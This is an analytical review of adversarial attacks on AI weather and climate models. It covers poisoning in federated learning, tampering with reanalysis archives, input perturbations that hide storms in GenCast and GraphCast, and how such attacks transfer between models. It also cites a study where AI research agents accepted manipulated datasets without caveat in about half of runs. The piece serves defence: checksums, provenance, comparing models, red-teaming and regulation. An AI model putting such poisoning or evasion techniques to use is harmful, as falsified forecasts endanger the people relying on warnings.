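In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) divided maps from CERRA, a European reanalysis with a 5.5 km grid, into nine regions and treated each as one participant in federated learning. The participants trained a shared network to forecast surface temperature three hours ahead. One, three or five of them trained on altered target temperatures.

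In the uniform attack, these participants lowered every target by 2 K. In the patch attack, they set one corner of each map, about a tenth of its area, to 45 °C, the highest temperature in the training data. The table shows results for attacks that began in the first round of training. The mean bias is for plain averaging, and the last two columns give mean squared errors in K².

| Attack | Corrupted participants | Mean bias | Error, plain mean | Error, trimmed mean |
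|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | −0.04 K | 4.12 | 4.39 |
| Uniform | 1 of 9 | −1.88 K | 7.74 | 4.68 |
| Uniform | 3 of 9 | −2.08 K | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| Uniform | 5 of 9 | −2.09 K | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| Patch | 1 of 9 | +0.39 K | 4.27 | 15.81 |
| Patch | 3 of 9 | +0.18 K | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| Patch | 5 of 9 | +1.11 K | 22.17 | 22.42 |

With plain averaging, a single corrupted participant made the shared model almost 2 K too cold. The patch attack did little harm until five participants carried it out. The error then rose more than fivefold, and regional biases exceeded 3.5 K. If all the extra warmth was in the altered corners, forecasts there were about 12 K too warm on average, an error that any comparison with thermometer readings would reveal.

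The trimmed mean almost eliminated the effect of the uniform attack, but raised the error by 6% when there was no attack. It did not help against the patch attack with five corrupted participants, and it made the error about four times as large as under plain averaging with one corrupted participant and about seven times as large with three. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that trimming removes the outlying weights produced by the uniform attack, but the patch attack produces weights within the natural range.

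That explanation does not fit all the figures. The server trimmed a fifth of the values, so it could discard at most two of the nine values at each end. When five participants were corrupted, they could still have supplied most of the remaining values, yet the error was slightly lower than with no attack. In the patch attack, trimming should have increased one participant's weight from one ninth to at most one fifth, which hardly explains a fourfold rise in error.

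The size of the uniform bias is also surprising. If one of nine participants pushes the model towards forecasts 2 K colder and the others do not, simple averaging suggests a shift of about 0.2 K, not the reported 1.9 K. Chichifoi and colleagues attribute the larger effect to repeated averaging, but the eight unaltered participants also pull the model back in every round. Neural networks need not behave like a simple average, so the result may be real. However, the tables give one figure per setting, without a range over repeated runs, and the errors for two different attacks that began later are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. The experiment is reasonable evidence that one participant can bias a shared model and that the trimmed mean is not a general defence, but its exact numbers need confirmation.

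Chichifoi and colleagues tested no other defence. They suggest that future methods use physical constraints, such as the smoothness of temperature in space and time. The server could more simply test each returned model on a small set of trusted data before including it. A uniform error of 2 K would stand out against the unaltered model's bias of 0.04 K, and so would a corner at 45 °C. A small bias in one region would be harder to find, because the trusted data would have to cover that region.

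### Checking an archive

The first defence for a central archive is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single temperature in the file produces a different code. A developer can compute the checksum of a downloaded file and compare it with the one the archive's operator published. Ideally, the operator digitally signs the checksum and publishes it through a separate channel, so that an intruder who alters the file cannot also replace its checksum.

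A checksum shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the checksum. It cannot detect observations that were already false when they entered the reanalysis, and it no longer matches once a developer has converted the file. Developers also need a provenance record, which lists the source and version of the data, every processing step, and who carried it out. With the original files and this record, another person can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

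The trained weights need the same protection. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums, signed versions and provenance checks at every stage of development, to stop an attacker from replacing a model with a poisoned one. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues reduced each of 35 groups of weights in the climate model ACE2-ERA5 by 10%, one group at a time, and 33 of the edits measurably shifted its average climate over a year. After that year, it was mostly no longer possible to tell from the simulated climate which weights they had changed. Their aim was to repair faults, but an attacker could make similar edits, which a checksum would detect without any simulation.

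The best evidence for provenance checks comes from outside meteorology. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, placed altered copies of social science and traffic data sets where AI research agents could find them. The agents drew the false conclusion without any caveat in about half of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in 6%. When the agents had to audit the data's provenance, they never drew the false conclusion without a caveat and flagged the manipulation in 77% of runs, although they still used the altered data in 40%. The most useful warning signs were contradictions with related data sets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. A careful attacker would avoid impossible values but would find it harder to avoid contradicting data held elsewhere.

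Meteorologists can check the ERA5 reanalysis for tampering by comparing it with other global reanalyses. NASA and the Japan Meteorological Agency, for example, produce their own, which an intruder who altered ERA5 would not have changed. Reanalyses always differ somewhat, so a defender should look for changes in the difference. Suppose the monthly temperatures of two reanalyses over a region normally differ by 0.5 °C, and this difference varies by 0.1 °C from month to month. An alteration of 0.05 °C would be too small to detect in one month. Over ten years, it would shift the average difference by more than five standard errors, if the monthly variations are independent. New satellites can cause similar jumps, so a jump would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering.

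This comparison has two weaknesses. First, reanalyses share many of their observations, so a false measurement could enter all of them. Some also depend on others, as CERRA does by taking its boundary values from ERA5. Second, datasets can differ widely even when nobody has altered them, especially for rain. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that ERA5 is too dry over north-western India and too wet over the south-east compared with Indian weather service data, and that a satellite product has a similar but weaker pattern. A modest alteration to rainfall could go unnoticed among such differences.

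Physical relationships offer another check. In a strong tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the slope of a pressure surface balances the wind:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here Z is the height of the pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 obey this balance closely. If an attacker lowers a 50 m/s wind at 50 km from the centre by 10%, the slope of the pressure surface there must fall by about 19% to keep the balance, taking f = 0.00005 per second. Weakening the archived winds would therefore leave a mismatch at every altered storm unless the attacker also adjusted the pressure surfaces, which someone who knew the rule could do.

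### Climate emulators and downscaling models

A climate emulator is a neural network that imitates a physics-based climate model or the climate in a reanalysis, using far less computation. A downscaling model adds local detail to coarse climate data. Searches of the preprint literature in early December 2026 found no study that attacks or defends either kind of model. Even their robustness to ordinary changes in conditions "remains poorly understood", according to *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026).

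AI weather and climate models both depend heavily on their training data. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that an emulator built to replace a physical model also reproduces that model's biases. It would presumably learn a deliberate bias in the same way, and exposing that bias might take decades of observations.

Tests against withheld data may not reveal tampering if those data come from the same source as the training data. Beucler and colleagues point out that testing an emulator on simulations from its reference model establishes "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth". If someone had altered all the reference simulations consistently, a faithful emulator would still pass. The same limitation applies to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), which compares AI climate models trained on data from 1979 to 2014. It tests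 them on data from 2015 to 2024, but the data for both periods come from ERA5.

A model's ordinary errors could also hide a manipulation. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) found that ACE2's northern winter land temperatures for 1996 to 2010 were on average 0.35 °C too cold and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, even though the model takes carbon dioxide into account. If the true warming were 0.2 °C per decade and an attacker removed a quarter of it from a 36-year training archive, the final years would be only 0.18 °C too cold. That is about half of ACE2's error, so researchers would probably blame the model rather than the data.

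Short tests can miss such a fault. In experiments by Pantiukhin and colleagues, changing the carbon dioxide input barely affected a six-hour forecast. In a related model, however, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. Climate emulators therefore need tests that last for simulated decades and include changes in greenhouse gases. Comparing several emulators is less conclusive because their results already differ widely. When the AIMIP researchers raised sea-surface temperatures uniformly, some models even simulated cooling over land.

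Downscaling models are easier to check for the past, because developers can compare the added detail with measurements from local stations and rain gauges. An alteration limited to the hottest days in the archive could pass most of these checks and still distort projections for a warmer climate, in which such days are common. Developers should therefore score the extremes separately, as with weather models. They also have time to train a second model on a separately obtained copy of the archive and compare the two models, though this would not reveal a change made to the archive before both copies were taken.

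## Protections outside the model

A weather service can also protect its forecasts by comparing them with others, securing the sources of its observations, restricting access to the AI model's weights, and having its own team attack the system to find weaknesses before an attacker does. None of these measures requires retraining the model or testing the input data for anomalies. Comparison with a physics-based forecast is the easiest to start with, because the large services already run both kinds of model, but it may not reveal the manipulation when both forecasts start from the same altered analysis.

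### Comparison with a physics-based forecast

The version of this check that needs the least computation runs the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues found this insufficient for two reasons. First, an attacker who hides a storm never triggers the check, because the AI forecast looks calm. Second, if the two forecasts differ about a predicted storm, the AI model may be right, since AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based models.

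The first objection doesn't apply to weather services that already run a physics-based model every day, as ECMWF, NOAA and Deutscher Wetterdienst still do. They can compare that model's forecast with the AI forecast everywhere, whether or not either shows a storm. A hidden cyclone would then appear in one forecast but not the other.

The second objection, that the two forecasts also disagree when there is no attack, is harder to answer. Suppose they disagree about a storm warning for a city on 18 days a year for ordinary reasons, and one attack adds a nineteenth. The disagreement alone does not show which of the 19 days was the attack. Staff can use disagreements to decide which forecasts to examine, but not as proof of tampering.

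The service also needs a rule for what to do when the two forecasts disagree. If it warns whenever either forecast shows a storm, an attacker has to fool both models to hide a storm but only one model to fake a storm. If it warns only when both forecasts show a storm, the reverse is true. For hurricanes the first rule seems better because a missed storm can kill many people, though it also produces more false alarms when there is no attack. A pooled ensemble such as NOAA's hybrid system falls between the two rules. If half its members came from the AI model and all of those showed a fake storm, the pooled forecast would give the storm a probability of at least 50%.

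All of this assumes the two forecasts fail independently, which they may not. ECMWF starts its AI ensemble from the same analysis as the control run of its physics-based model, so a falsified analysis enters both. If the perturbation exploits a quirk of the AI network, the physics-based forecast should barely change, and the disagreement would expose the attack. If the perturbation grows through a process that also occurs in the real atmosphere, both models could predict the same false storm. Ueyama and colleagues left tests on a physics-based model for future work, so it is unknown how often each would happen. In Canada, where an AI forecast guides the physics-based model, an error in the AI forecast can also spread to the physics-based one.

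A forecast from another weather centre is a more independent check. The other centre uses many of the same satellites, but it produces its analysis with its own assimilation system, so a pattern designed to survive assimilation at one centre would probably look different in the other's analysis.

### What the ensemble spread can show

An ensemble from a single model offers much less protection. In the simple linear model used earlier, member i forecasts

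yᵢ = w·(x + δ + eᵢ) = w·x + w·δ + w·eᵢ

where δ is the attacker's perturbation and eᵢ is the small random change that sets this member apart from the others. The attack shifts every member by the same amount, w·δ, and leaves the spread unchanged. If the members would have forecast between 8 and 12 mm of rain and the attack adds 50 mm, they now forecast between 58 and 62 mm and look just as certain as before.

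Real models are not linear, so an attack may change the spread somewhat. But the attacks on GenCast moved the median of five members past the threshold for extreme weather, so at least three of the five crossed it. A narrow spread is therefore no evidence that the analysis has not been manipulated.

Mahendran and colleagues expect more from combining several models. They assume that an attack that hides an extreme event pushes the input only just across the boundary between "event" and "no event". This boundary differs slightly between models, so the attacker would need a change that works on all or most of them. There may be no such change that still looks like natural noise. In other cases, they suggest that a wider spread in the models' predictions might at least indicate low confidence. They did not test either idea.

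### Whether an attack on one model affects another

How much a second AI model helps depends on how much an attack on the first model also affects the second. Ueyama and colleagues measured this for the 219 cases of extreme rain in which they had applied the attack of Imgrund and colleagues to GenCast. They fed the same altered states into GraphCast and compared its rain forecasts with and without the changes. They repeated the test with their own gentler method.

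Vonich and Hakim (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used a gradient search to improve forecasts rather than falsify them, adjusting GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. They did this for 732 start times in 2020 and then gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather.

| Changes to the starting state | Effect on the original model | Effect on the second model |
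|---|---|---|
| Attack on GenCast, tried on GraphCast | 95% less rain | 48% less rain |
| Gentler method on GenCast (strongest setting), tried on GraphCast | 85% less rain | 56% less rain |
| Improvements for GraphCast, tried on Pangu-Weather | 86% less error at ten days | at most 21% less error, at four days |

The attack can hide a storm in GraphCast's forecast even with half the effect it has on GenCast, although Ueyama and colleagues describe this transfer as limited. In GraphCast, 81% of the grid points with extreme rain still dropped below the threshold, which was about 67 mm above normal. If both models would have forecast 100 mm in 12 hours without the attack, GenCast would forecast 5 mm after it and GraphCast 52 mm. A forecaster could see that the models disagreed, but neither would predict an extreme event.

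The gentler changes kept about two thirds of their effect in GraphCast, compared with half for the attack. Plausibility checks on the input may push attackers towards changes that look more like real weather, and those changes may be the ones that work on several models.

Comparing different models' forecasts over the whole globe may reveal more than comparing them only at the threatened place. The attack changed rain outside the target area by an average of 0.44 mm per grid point in GenCast, but by only 0.03 mm in GraphCast. It also disturbed GenCast's forecasts of extreme rain elsewhere, which Ueyama and colleagues measured with a score that is 1 when two forecasts have extreme rain in the same neighbourhoods and 0 when they have none in common. The score between the attacked and original forecasts was 0.47 to 0.58. This would help a defender only if untouched forecasts from different models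 normally agree much better than that, which the study does not report. A more careful attacker could also cause fewer side effects by using the gentler method, which kept the score at about 0.96 or higher.

Single cases can be misleading here. The 732 cases showed that the adjustments owed more to the model's faults than Vonich and Hakim had inferred from an earlier test on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. They had based that inference on finding similar improvements in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

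Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept an adjustment to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%. This was not an attack either, but it suggests that a second model would protect much less against someone who took both models into account. A test in which attacks designed for one model fail on another therefore overstates the protection.

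Results from outside meteorology are more encouraging. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests on networks that simulate the flow of heat and coolant in nuclear systems. Attacks made for one network design succeeded 83% of the time on that design but only 2 to 6% of the time on the others. Attacks made for two other designs transferred 9 to 36% of the time. The researchers recommend combining networks of different designs. Weather models may share more faults, because most were trained on the same reanalysis. In the *FABLE* study, Deng and colleagues list transfer between weather models as a question for future work.

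### Securing the sources

Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the practical defences are mostly procedures that keep the data sources secure. They recommend controlling who can access the data, encrypting satellite data during processing, and protecting the supercomputers. ECMWF uses defence in depth, in which an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. It divides its data-centre network into security zones so that staff can control and monitor the traffic between them more reliably, which is particularly important where outside cloud providers are involved.

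In September 2014, according to Arif and colleagues, attackers exploited weaknesses in NOAA's computer security, compromised four of its websites and temporarily disrupted its satellite image feeds. Deng and colleagues add, in their study of cyclone tracks, that NWP models used the disrupted data. An interruption is obvious at once, unlike a small falsification, so the incident shows that outsiders can get into such systems but not that they can change the data unnoticed.

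Encryption prevents outsiders from reading data. A digital signature shows the recipient who sent the data and whether anyone has changed them since. Weather services share most of their observations, so signatures matter more than encryption here. But like a checksum, a signature cannot show that a measurement is true. If someone heats a thermometer, as may have happened at Charles de Gaulle airport, the station sends a false reading with a valid signature. The same applies if a satellite operator falsifies data before sending them. Mahendran and colleagues call it "not unthinkable" that a state might manipulate its own weather satellites as part of an attack.

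### Using only trusted observations

A forecasting service that distrusts an operator can exclude that operator's data. Imgrund and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical uses, such as military and space operations. They accept that it may make forecasts less accurate but do not estimate by how much. They also note that an attacker might still compromise a trusted source undetected.

Weather centres measure such losses with data-denial experiments, in which they repeat past forecasts without one group of observations. ECMWF researchers did this for Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. Without data from polar-orbiting satellites, forecasts made four to five days ahead no longer gave useful warning that the storm would hit the New Jersey coast. These experiments usually leave out a type of satellite or instrument, so they do not show directly how much worse forecasts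 would be if one country's data were excluded.

The effect of excluding distrusted satellites would depend on which countries a weather service distrusts. Imgrund and colleagues counted 66 American, European and Chinese satellites. A European service would lose 3 of them if it excluded only the Chinese ones, but 52 if it trusted only European ones. The number of satellites is a rough guide at best, because some carry far more useful instruments than others.

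Excluding sources also gives each remaining source more influence. In the temperature example from the first section, each of n station readings gets a weight of 1/(n + 4).

| Stations used | Typical error of the estimate | Effect of adding 1 °C to one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 °C | 0.04 °C |
| 5 | 0.67 °C | 0.11 °C |

If the service drops 15 of its 20 stations, the estimate becomes less accurate, and an attacker who controls one of the remaining five has almost three times as much influence as before. Excluding sources therefore makes sense only if they are much more likely to be false than the others.

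A less drastic option is to keep all the data in the main analysis, make a second analysis from trusted observations alone, and run the AI model from both. If the two forecasts differed greatly, the less trusted data would be responsible, but staff would still have to decide whether those data were false or contained something the trusted sources had missed. The extra AI forecast would take only minutes, but the second assimilation would need far more computing.

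### Open or closed weights

An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute its gradients, so they would have to submit altered inputs and observe the resulting forecasts. According to Imgrund and colleagues, such attacks typically need at least about 1,000 attempts. That would take about 500 days with one forecast every 12 hours, or 250 days with one every six hours. The weather would also differ between attempts, so the attacker would need a change that worked in many situations.

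An attacker would also find it hard to hide so many attempts. In the GenCast study, even the ideal variance test detected only 0.2% of the rain attacks, but if each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of detection, the chance of at least one alarm in 1,000 attempts would be about 86%.

Keeping weights secret would protect less than these figures suggest, because an attacker could work with a similar public model instead. For example, NOAA's AI ensemble and Canada's GEML are both based on GraphCast, which is public. An attacker could also use a secret model's published forecasts to train another model to imitate it. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow, because the attacker could not choose the inputs.

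Secrecy would also harm research. Mahendran and colleagues point out that openness helps others to correct errors, understand how a model works and build on it. Outside researchers needed public weights to find the weaknesses in GenCast and GraphCast.

As a compromise, a service could publish each model's weights only after its successor has gone into operation. Researchers would then study a slightly outdated model, and attackers would have to rely on their changes carrying over to the new one. The more attacks transfer between successive versions, the less this would help, and they may well transfer better than between GenCast and GraphCast.

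### Red-teaming and human forecasters

In red-teaming, an organisation has a team attack its own systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The US military developed the method during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Mahendran and colleagues recommend it for weather centres, partly because there are no standard tests yet for poisoned training data and altered inputs. They cite a classification of attacks in which NIST, the US standards institute, leaves open whether the conflict between performance and security can be resolved.

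A red team inside a weather centre could alter archived observations from a single satellite, pass them through the centre's real quality control and assimilation, and measure how much of the change reaches the analysis. Outside researchers have had to make assumptions about this. The team could also show the resulting forecasts to duty forecasters who don't know about the test, to see whether they notice the manipulation.

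Forecasters would probably recognise a crude attack. Arif and colleagues concede that a meteorologist could easily spot their unrestricted attack on FourCastNet, because the altered fields develop in noticeably different ways. Forecasters would be less likely to notice manipulation in a forecast like the one for Cyclone Amphan, in which the storm appeared to weaken naturally over the ocean. Mahendran and colleagues warn that people under time pressure may be unable to interpret an AI system's output properly, and recommend training staff in how AI works and giving them enough time to examine results.

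Software that explains a forecast could help forecasters spot manipulated data. A saliency map, for example, uses the same gradients that attackers use to mark the grid points that influence a forecast most. If a rain forecast for Lisbon depended mainly on the air over Australia, a forecaster would have reason to distrust it. But Mahendran and colleagues list several weaknesses of such methods. A small change to the input can completely alter the explanation while hardly affecting the forecast, and two models trained on the same data can produce very different explanations. An attacker can also change a forecast while keeping its explanation the same, so a normal-looking explanation does not show that the input is genuine.

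### The EU AI Act and voluntary codes

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, as Mahendran and colleagues quote it, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained parts of a model, and inputs designed to make the model err. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Applied to weather forecasting, these rules would cover most of the defences discussed so far, though the quoted passages don't specify how effective a defence has to be.

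According to Mahendran and colleagues, the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting because sovereign states are responsible for issuing weather warnings and advice. That explains why national warnings fall outside the Act, but less clearly why a private company's forecasts should. A forecast can also feed into a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used as a safety component in an electricity supply. The developer of that system would then have to consider the risk of false weather data, even if the forecaster had no such duty.

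The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class. Mahendran and colleagues mainly recommend that meteorologists write such codes, with requirements for cybersecurity and human oversight, and they are preparing practical guidelines as a model. They also suggest external audits, security certificates and openness about attempted attacks. A code could commit weather services to regular red-teaming and to reporting suspicious data to one another. It would offer less protection against false data from abroad, because a voluntary promise would hardly deter a state that intended to falsify its satellite data.

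### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models until services can fully trust their data sources. A service that relies on dozens of foreign satellites cannot meet that condition, so in practice this means waiting for much more robust models. Mahendran and colleagues say an attack would take substantial resources, and they think a disaster is very unlikely to go unpredicted because of an attack. They recommend better security instead of a delay. Two ECMWF employees reviewed their white paper, but it does not represent the centre's official position.

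The two groups disagree more about what services should do than about who could carry out an attack. Imgrund and colleagues also think an attack may be beyond ordinary cybercriminals and name states as the more likely attackers. The need for substantial resources makes betting fraud or vandalism less of a concern, but it is much less of an obstacle for a government that already operates weather satellites.

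ECMWF was already running AIFS operationally when the first version of the attack study appeared in April 2025, and NOAA and Deutscher Wetterdienst have since introduced AI models despite the call for a delay. ECMWF, NOAA and Google do not appear to have responded publicly to that call. Imgrund and colleagues reported their findings to Google's GenCast team and hoped to work with it on countermeasures, but no result of that contact appears to be public.

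The case for a general delay in adopting AI models is weak as long as physics-based models keep running, because forecasters can compare the two kinds of forecast. A delay would deprive users of better forecasts every day to guard against an attack that nobody has yet observed. The case would be much stronger if a service planned to retire its physics-based model or to issue warnings automatically from an AI forecast. Before doing either, a service should know how its AI model responds to altered observations that have passed through the service's own assimilation system.
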